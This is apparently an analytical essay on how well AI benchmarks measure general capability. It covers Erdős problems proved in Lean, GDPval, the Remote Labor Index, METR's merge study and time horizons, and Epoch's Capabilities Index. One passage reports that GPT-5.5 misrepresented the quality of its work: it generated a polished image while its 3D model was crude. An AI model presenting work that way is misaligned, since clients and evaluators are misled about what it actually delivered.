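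A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A separate program checks that the model hasn't altered the statement or assumed the conclusion. The model has no internet access, but it has mathematical software and 476,000 older research papers. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, and the attempt ends after 72 hours of work or $300 of computation.

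Astra resolved 2 of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 resolved none.

With so few successes, it is natural to wonder whether Astra was just lucky. If Sol had the same 3% chance on every problem, it would still score zero about one time in eight. But Epoch also made many less systematic attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists the successes:

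| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra reliably resolved problems 74 and 126, the two that counted towards its score. The other models failed on both, so Astra's lead was probably real. Results on the other three problems depended heavily on the budget. Astra also disproved problem 1 during the benchmark run, but Epoch didn't count the result because it cost $405.

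Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that for a set of *n* numbers, the largest must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra proved that no such fraction exists. Its proof doesn't show how many numbers a set needs before the largest can fall below a given fraction of 2^*n*, though Bloom thinks a little more work could establish this.

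All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems resolved. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 for each of the two problems it resolved. The extra spending went to three more resolutions, repeat solutions of the easier problems, and 172 failed attempts on 56 other problems.

### What a score of 3% means

In the same month, Astra scored 97.6% on the research-level problems in Tier 4, each written by someone who knew the answer, and 3% on a set of Erdős problems. The Erdős problems were chosen because every mathematician who had tried them had failed, some over several decades, so the human score in August was 0% by construction. Most professional mathematicians would also score zero if they had three days per problem. Astra's 3% therefore doesn't count against it as the same score on ARC-AGI-2 counted against o3, since ordinary people could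 solve most of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

The highest possible score is also unknown, because a few of the conjectures may be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's standard axioms.

Requiring a Lean proof makes the test even harder. A human author can cite a known theorem in one line, but a model may have to prove the theorem itself if Lean's library lacks it. When an OpenAI system disproved another Erdős conjecture in May, its argument took 18 pages, and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. Some of the failed attempts may have contained a good idea that the model couldn't formalise for $300. Epoch could check this by having mathematicians read the transcripts of a few promising failures.

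The low score is still evidence of how often such breakthroughs happen. Astra failed on 66 of 68 problems at Epoch's budget, whereas someone who read only OpenAI's announcements might suppose that it can solve most problems.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had resolved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The solutions may end up in the training data of future models, so Epoch plans to exclude any problem solved before a model's training cutoff. A new model could soon be tested on only 51 problems.

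### The Navier–Stokes claim

OpenAI's best-known mathematical results come from models more capable than Astra. On 8 September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's proof gives an example of a spiralling vortex that does. An outside force acts on the fluid in this example, which the official problem statement allows.

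OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found the proof. On 1 September, its researchers heard a rumour that two of the seven Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and they started a new internal model on all the open ones. After the model solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, they moved agents (copies of the model that work with tools) to Navier–Stokes. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents working at once. The researchers encouraged different approaches and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. The proof took 88 hours and, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), cost millions of dollars.

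This was a much less controlled test than Epoch's. People chose the problem, redirected the effort when it looked promising and helped spread ideas. The rumour, which concerned work by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, also suggested that the problem might now be solvable. OpenAI denies having seen the pair's work before they released it, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

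Astra translated the proof into Lean and checked it, which took another 17 hours. Lean can confirm that each step follows from the last, but people still have to confirm that the code states the right problem. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the 166-page paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

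Mathematicians generally believe the result, but NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that they had learned very little from it because the paper was so hard to read. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

### The 722 manuscripts

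OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and on 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by the model, arranged in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly all the results came from one agent responding to one prompt. This effort was therefore very different from the one on Navier–Stokes.

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of about 9%, but this can't be compared with Astra's 3%. A group may contain several results, OpenAI decided which results were significant enough to publish, and outsiders don't know how hard the other problems were. Still, OpenAI disclosed more than it had in August, when it announced ten results from an internal version of Astra and, as Willison pointed out at the time, didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the October failures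 too.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Nobody appears to have published a systematic review of the whole collection by December, and mathematicians expect that understanding it will take months or years.

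The Lean proofs deserve more confidence, although few people understand them yet. The day after their release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that hardly any human had understood any of them. One concerns the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even good approximate answers to many optimisation problems are hard to compute. Aaronson's wife, who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, thought this proof read as if its author were on psychedelics.

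Astra didn't write these manuscripts or find the Navier–Stokes proof, so they aren't evidence about what it can do. The relevant evidence is its Tier 4 score, its work on the Erdős problems and, if the internal version was similar enough, the ten results from August.

### Research mathematics and simple games

Models that do well at research mathematics can still do poorly at games. GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of Bloom's problems but was otherwise strong at research mathematics, and it scored only 7.8% on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4, where each problem would take a specialist hours or days, while Anthropic's models of that class scored around 20% on games that members of the public had learned in half an hour.

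One explanation is that knowledge helps in mathematics. Language models are trained on far more mathematics than any person could read, and solving a problem may require a forgotten lemma from another field. ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to make such knowledge useless. Researchers who tested AI on a different set of open conjectures found that giving it a library of papers made no difference to its accuracy. The models may have already learned what they needed in training, or they may have used the library poorly.

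Another possible explanation for the gap is that models have had more practice at mathematics. Software can check many mathematical answers, so a model can train on its own successful solutions. Developers could train models on invented games in the same way, since a game also shows when a player has won. But they had been training models on mathematics for years, whereas the foundation previewed ARC-AGI-3 in 2025 and released the full benchmark only a few months before it tested Sol. If practice is the main reason for the gap, the gap should shrink as developers train models on games, whether or not the models get better at learning in general.

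Checking also helps the model during the test. In Epoch's Erdős benchmark, a model could try a step in Lean, read the error message and try again as often as its budget allowed. In a game, every experiment uses up a move and lowers the score. A model that learns through many failed attempts would look much better at mathematics than at games.

The interface also affects results. Epoch's Erdős software gave models persistent memory, while the official game harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every turn. This difference explains only part of the gap, because Sol scored just 38.3% on the public games even when OpenAI gave it better memory.

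An evaluator could test the memory explanation in mathematics by giving a model Tier 4 problems and deleting its private reasoning every time it ran a program, leaving only the notes it had chosen to write. If its scores then fell as sharply as Astra's game scores did without the adapter, much of the contrast between mathematics and games would come from the test conditions.

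## Work judged by the people who would use it

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which is usually nothing like an ARC puzzle or an Erdős problem. In autumn 2025, two groups published tests made from real jobs. In OpenAI's GDPval, the best model matched or beat an experienced professional on nearly half of the tasks. But in the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the best system completed only 2.5% of the projects to a standard a client would accept.

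### GDPval: tasks from 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations that together pay Americans about $3 trillion a year. Among occupations that people do mostly on a computer, these have the highest total wages in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product.

People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a quote for a client, using a price spreadsheet and international standards available online. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

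For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the models' work with a professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. The blinding wasn't perfect, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time, so a fair amount of the result depends on taste.

Experts rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as a professional's or better. By February 2026 the best score was 74%, according to *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). GPT-5.2 Pro reached that score by winning 60% of its comparisons outright and tying 14%.

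A 60% win rate on GDPval isn't enough to show that a model meets the Charter's definition. GDPval leaves out manual labour, as well as computer work that requires proprietary software, a lot of unwritten knowledge or conversations with other people. Each task also comes with all the information the model needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Employees often have to work out what their task is before they start, and GDPval hardly tests this.

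A good win rate also saves less time than one might expect, because somebody has to check the work. Suppose an expert asks a model to do a task, reviews the result and redoes the whole task if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is:

*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

The total time per task with AI is *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*, where *M* is the model's working time, *R* is the review time, *w* is the model's win rate and *H* is the time the expert would need without AI. On the 220 tasks, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, roughly one-ninetieth of the expert's time, but its win rate was 39%. The total is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which saves only 11%. With the older GPT-4o, whose win rate was 12.5%, the expert would have finished sooner without the model. With everything else unchanged, a win rate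 of 74% would reduce the total to about 219 minutes.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts every loss as useless. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review a sample of GPT-5's losses. The experts rated only about 29% of them as bad or catastrophic. Most of the rest were usable but worse than the professional's work, and in 23% of cases the second expert preferred GPT-5's version.

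OpenAI did not include a GDPval score in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. The nearest evidence comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own version of the test, GDPval-AA. Astra scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means that Sol's work would win about 56% of comparisons between the two. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have stopped too early. GDPval-AA uses an AI judge to compare models with each other and includes no human work, so it can't show how Astra compares with a professional.

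### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected projects that people had already completed. Most came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, who received an average of $41 per sample of old work. Each of the 240 projects consists of the brief, the files needed to do the job and the freelancer's finished version. The freelancers reported spending an average of 28.9 hours per project, with a median of 11.5. The average price of a project was $633.

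One project asks for a 3D model of earbuds and five animations that show their features. Another asks for an arrangement of "Singin' in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments. Only ten projects are public. Descriptions of the others don't appear in web searches, so models are unlikely to have memorised them.

Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. The AI succeeds if its work fulfils the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it. Three evaluators vote on each project, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that they agree 94.4% of the time. This is limited evidence that their judgments are reliable, because agreement is easy when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would agree about 94% of the time.

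| Date | System | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave Fable 5's score as 16.1% when the results came out, but both organisations behind the index list it as 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects.

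Better models explain only part of the sixfold rise, because the harness improved too. According to Brand and Burnham, the first systems had an hour per project and little relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July, models had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent also criticised each piece of work so that the first could revise it. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 better isolates the effect of the model, because both used this harness. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects, but its budget was $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8, because it costs more to run.

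### Why the two scores are so far apart

In February 2026 the best scores were 74% on GDPval and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index. A gap remains when the same model is tested on both. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval but completed only four of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, or 1.7%.

Task length probably explains little of the gap between the GDPval and freelance results, although the average freelance project takes a person four times as long as the average GDPval task. On GDPval, models do best on tasks that take under two hours, and their win rate falls steadily as tasks get longer. But the Center for AI Safety found that models succeeded as often on long freelance projects as on short ones, or slightly more often. A model may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a musician could transcribe quickly, yet produce in minutes a piece of digital art that would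 take a person hours.

Missing context doesn't explain it either, because both tests supply all the necessary information, as Brand and Burnham point out. It is a reason to expect models to do worse in an ordinary office than on either test.

A stricter standard of acceptance might explain some of the difference. The scoring rules are similar, since both tests count a tie with the human as a success. However, a freelance project may have many parts, and a serious fault in one can make the whole project unacceptable. If a project has ten parts and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete about 11% of such projects.

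The type of work probably matters most. GDPval mostly involves research and writing, and its results are usually text or office documents. The freelance projects involve a lot of 3D modelling, video, audio and design, which are harder for models. Scale Labs analysed the early failures and found poor quality in 45.6% of them, often work that looked childish or amateurish. In 35.7%, something was incomplete or missing, and 17.6% had technical problems such as corrupt files. Some had more than one fault. Some work was also inconsistent, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next.

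The choice of projects also widened the gap. Evaluators had to be able to inspect the results in a web viewer, so Mazeika and colleagues excluded work such as back-end programming, which models are comparatively good at. They also excluded anything that involved talking to clients, and including that work might have lowered the scores. The 74% and 4% figures are therefore results for two different samples of computer work, not estimates of how much of the economy's work AI can do.

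Models also sometimes misrepresent the quality of their work. One architecture project required a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and a realistic picture of it. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Evaluators noticed this only because they opened the 3D model in the right software.

An AI judge often misses flaws that human evaluators catch. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until it accepted about as much of the older models' work as people did. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators had accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. An AI judge may therefore be good enough for comparing models but not for deciding whether a model can do a job.

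### Code that passes its tests

In programming, too, work can pass a test without satisfying a person. The tests in SWE-bench Verified, the set of bug fixes described earlier, check whether the code works. An open-source project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else alone. They review each proposed change, called a pull request, and decide whether to merge it.

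METR first looked at this in 2025 with 18 large tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often wrote code that passed the tests, but METR's reviewers judged none of it ready to merge. The study was small, and the reviewers were METR's own staff.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the code. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes.

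The 68% shows how subjective the decision to merge is, and METR used it as the baseline. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's fixes, METR counted this as 50%, because 34 is half of 68. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on automatic tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

Some fixes were rejected for poor style, but others broke something else or didn't fix the bug. The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 had only a few more fixes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due only to code quality. METR also found weak evidence that maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than test scores. This difference mostly disappears if one counts only models that were the best available at the time.

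The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would usually get comments and revise. Better instructions about each project's conventions might also have prevented many of the rejections, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The study does show that a 60% score on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of real issues without help.

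Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has turned the maintainers' standard into a benchmark. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote the original tasks from projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that that version's grading combines hidden tests with criteria the maintainers wrote. The criteria cover style and the project's conventions as well as whether the code works.

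FrontierCode 2.0, which came out in October 2026, has 132 private tasks. Artificial Analysis ran each one three times, and Claude Opus 5.5 led with 46%. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each scored 42%. With 132 tasks, a score of 46% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the order of these four models is uncertain.

Some checks are "blocking", and code that fails any one of them scores zero. This makes the benchmark realistic, because a maintainer won't merge a change that deletes users' data, even if the rest of it is excellent. But a 46% score is then compatible with a high success rate on the individual checks. If each task had ten independent blocking checks, a 92.5% success rate on each would produce that score.

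However, an AI judge, rather than a maintainer, applies the written criteria to the models' answers, according to Artificial Analysis's description of the method. Specific criteria leave less room for error than asking whether a client would be satisfied, but the Center for AI Safety's experience is a reason to have people check a sample of the judge's decisions. Until somebody publishes such a check, the 46% is an estimate of what maintainers would accept.

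### METR's time horizon

METR is better known for its time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A 50% time horizon of one hour means that the model is expected to succeed at half of the tasks that take a person an hour. The model might finish such a task in five minutes, so the figure doesn't mean that it can work for an hour without supervision.

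METR estimates the horizon in four steps:

1. It collects tasks, mostly in software, that range from a few seconds to many hours of human work.
2. It times skilled people on the tasks, or estimates the time where it has no measurement.
3. It has the model attempt each task several times and records how often it succeeds.
4. It fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and reads off where the curve crosses 50%.

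The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter because a model that succeeds half the time on hour-long tasks can be more reliable only on easier ones, and in METR's tasks the shorter ones are usually easier. When METR introduced the measure in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. With those two values, the curve is:

Chance of success = 60 / (60 + *t*)

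where *t* is the human time in minutes. For a 15-minute task this gives 60/75, or 80%, and for a four-hour task it gives 60/300, or 20%.

Long horizons are hard to measure because few of METR's tasks take a person more than a working day. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Suppose two models have horizons of 16 and 32 hours, and their curves have the same shape as the one above. The first should succeed at 67% of eight-hour tasks, and the second at 80%. On 20 such tasks, the expected difference is fewer than three successes. Luck or a couple of faulty tasks could easily make one model look like the other, so a measured horizon could double without any real improvement.

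How long a task takes a human depends on who does it. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to resolve the same issues in its own code. A one-hour horizon measured against newcomers could therefore mean only a few minutes of work for someone who knows the project well.

METR also checked whether its tasks were too tidy. It scored the longer ones on 16 features that make real work messy, such as whether a mistake is irreversible and whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. But their scores improved at about the same rate on the messier half as on the tidier half, so the progress wasn't confined to tidy problems. The main weakness is that even the messier tasks weren't very messy. None had more than 8 of the 16 features, and the average was about 3.

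Gary Marcus has objected that METR's headline figure requires a model to succeed only half the time. Clients would not accept that error rate from an accountant preparing their tax returns. METR replies that it can estimate the 50% level most robustly, and that it also reports the 80% horizon, which has grown at about the same rate.

This is a good answer to the claim that METR's trend depends on the choice of 50%, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to trust a model with important work. By the formula above, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds, and even that is a guess, because it depends on the shape of the curve where there is little data. If 2% of the tasks have faulty marking, no model can reach 99%. So METR's measurements can show rapid progress without showing that models are reliable enough for most jobs, and Marcus is right to distinguish the two.

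The time-horizon method also doesn't work for every kind of job, because it assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons for the freelance projects but gave up because AI was no less successful on projects that took people longer. METR's figures therefore apply mainly to software and similar work, and can't show that a model with a 16-hour horizon can do two days' work in design or music.

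### What a failed project shows

A model can fail a freelance project because of its tools rather than the novelty of the task, and a human designer with the same tools would have had similar trouble. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux computers used in the Remote Labor Index, so models have to use free alternatives that Brand and Burnham consider less capable. Some early systems also had to make videos with a separate video generator, and failed when it got the lettering wrong.

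Poor instructions are another possible cause. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt telling it to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting. The squares disappeared, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 points. The prompt contained no advice about any particular task, so GPT-5 must already have been able to find these errors but hadn't checked for them.

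A model may also be able to do the work but not consistently. If it completes a project in one attempt out of five, a single failure is weak evidence that it can't do that kind of project. Running each project several times would help distinguish unreliability from inability, but this is expensive when human evaluators have to inspect every result.

Success is also ambiguous. The private projects protect well against memorised answers, which helps with step 2 of the inference from a score to AGI. But the researchers chose them to represent ordinary work, not to be unlike anything in the training data. A client who wants a different stone in her engagement ring is asking for something that has never existed, yet there are many pictures and models of similar rings. An AI that did this job well would have shown a useful skill, but not much ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

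If most paid work is routine, this matters less for the Charter's definition than for ARC Prize's. The Charter's definition requires breadth, and GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are better evidence of breadth than any number of puzzles. Fable 5's score of 15.8% is strong evidence that the model was not broad enough in July, at least with the tools it was given.

All of these tests are also stricter than real clients in one way, because the model gets no feedback it could use to revise its work. Fable 5's version of the ring looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded, and the Center for AI Safety judged the work unprofessional. A freelancer who submitted the same design would probably hear from the client about the prongs and fix them. None of the published scores measures how often a model could fix its work after such feedback.

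## How well scores on one test predict scores on another

Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on research mathematics and 15.8% on freelance projects. Scores on two tests can differ this much and still be closely correlated if the same models do well on both, which is generally the case. A model's results on familiar benchmarks are a good guide to how it will rank on another benchmark, but a poor guide to its score on a new kind of test.

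### A common factor

Epoch AI measured how far benchmarks agree by calculating rank correlations between them. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation across 17 benchmarks (Epoch's description of its method says 15) was 0.73. At that level, a model that beats another on one benchmark will also beat it on a second roughly three times out of four. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, agreed nearly as well (median 0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (median 0.79).

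Psychologists have known about a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. He proposed that a general factor lay behind all the marks. One way to look for such a factor in benchmark scores is principal component analysis, which goes roughly like this:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale the columns so that scores vary equally in all of them.
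2. Find the weighted sum of benchmarks that varies most from model to model. This is the first component.
3. Remove everything that the first component accounts for, then look for the next largest component in what is left.
4. Stop when the components are no larger than the ones that random numbers would produce.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance in scores between models. With 30 unrelated benchmarks, each component would account for only about 3%, apart from chance. Every benchmark had a positive weight on the first component, so a model with a high value on it tends to do better on all of them.

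The second component was barely larger than chance would produce. It had positive weights for tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weights for tests of video understanding and for FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch thinks this reflects Anthropic's priorities, since the company had concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. The remaining components looked like noise.

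The first component may look larger than it is because most models have never been run on most of the tests, and Epoch estimated each missing score from five similar cases. A model with an unusual weakness on a test it hadn't been run on would therefore look normal.

The number of factors also depends on which tests are analysed. Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, covers 100 open-weight models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It found two dimensions, general reasoning and safety, without any information about what each benchmark was for. But ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a set of safety tests, and Ai2 acknowledges that a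 different selection could produce different dimensions. These studies can show only how many factors are needed to describe the results of the chosen tests, not how many abilities language models have in total.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension describes most of the differences between models, it makes sense to give each model a single number. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare pupils who had sat different exams. The same problem arises with AI, because a model from 2023 has probably never been tested on a benchmark from 2026. Models tested on both old and new benchmarks make it possible to place the others on the same scale.

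Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability (its index value), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the benchmark scores. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

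Epoch compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more index points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty, but it saturates sooner.

Epoch describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* correctly objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of each step, as they do for IQ. Ten more points multiply a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same amount anywhere on the scale, but they needn't make the same difference to what people can do with the model. The objection doesn't affect how the models rank.

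### Tests outside the index

The formula fits many of the scores well. For example, GPT-5.2 Pro had an index value of about 155, which gives an expected ARC-AGI score of 88%, and the ARC Prize Foundation measured 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1. But the index is calculated partly from ARC-AGI results, so this match isn't a prediction. Epoch also found a median rank correlation of 0.90 between the index and the benchmarks that make it up, which isn't a prediction for the same reason. Even though the index includes these benchmarks, the lowest correlation was only 0.46.

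A fairer test would leave out a benchmark, calculate the index from the others and predict the missing scores. Epoch doesn't appear to have published such a test for each benchmark in turn. The closest evidence is in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, which compared its capability scale with METR's time horizons. According to a reader's notes on the paper, scores on a single benchmark typically explained 62% of the variation in time horizons, and the combined scale explained more. A few single benchmarks explained more than the combined scale, but each had at most 13 models in common with METR's data, so their advantage was probably noise. METR's horizons have since become part of the index, so they can no longer serve as an independent check.

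A method from Ai2 correctly predicted whether a model would get a held-out question right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a baseline that assumes a model does about equally well on every question in a benchmark. But the held-out questions came from the same 16 benchmarks, so the result shows that the method can fill gaps in familiar tests. The models were also old, all released by March 2025.

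ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test of how well Epoch AI's index predicts scores, because the index doesn't include it. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the index's 59 benchmarks, among them the first two versions of ARC-AGI. The table compares index values with ARC-AGI-3 scores in the foundation's Standard harness. Astra's index value was calculated slightly later than the others.

| Model | Index value | 90% interval | ARC-AGI-3 |
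|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 154.1–157.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 154.6–158.4 | Under 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 155.6–159.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 156.4–161.5 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | – | 62.7% |

The two measures put the models in quite similar order. Without GPT-5.4, the rank correlation is 0.82, higher than is typical for two benchmarks. But all of the agreement comes from the three strongest models, and the rank correlation among the other four is exactly zero.

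The index is much less useful for predicting the size of each jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores. From Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5, the index rose by nearly 4 points while ARC-AGI-3 scores stayed close to zero. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Opus 5, the index rose by half a point and the ARC-AGI-3 score rose by 22 percentage points.

In the spring of 2026, someone who knew that Astra would have an index value of 167 could have used the formula to predict its ARC-AGI-3 score. Starting from GPT-5.5's 0.43% and assuming that ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as ARC-AGI, they would have predicted 2.4%. Astra scored 62.7%. Its index value was unremarkable, since Epoch's trend for its release date was 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8.

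The data fit many different curves, because so few models scored between the bottom and the top and their positions on the index are so uncertain. A steeper curve, fitted afterwards to pass through GPT-5.5 and Astra, needs a slope of about 0.72, more than three times the slope for ARC-AGI. It predicts 2.3% for Sol and 3.4% for Opus 5, and both models scored much higher. But if Opus 5's true index value is at the top of its interval, the same curve predicts 24%, which isn't far from its actual score of 30.16%. The formula may also have the wrong shape for ARC-AGI-3, whose scores measure efficiency as well as the proportion of levels completed. In addition, the harness affected some models more than others.

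By November there was little relationship left to measure between Epoch's index and ARC-AGI-3, because several models were already close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and had little room to improve. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached a record index value of 174. This may not be strictly comparable with the September values, because Epoch changed its statistical method in 2026 to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

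### When a correlation misleads

Scores on two benchmarks can correlate because the benchmarks are similar or because the same training improves both. Many benchmarks in the index test mathematics or programming, so training a model on problems that can be checked automatically may raise many of its scores without making it better at work that is hard to check.

The correlation between two tests also depends on the range of models compared. Epoch warns that models released far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. METR's data, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, children's shoe sizes and vocabularies are closely related in a sample ranging from toddlers to teenagers, but hardly at all among ten-year-olds.

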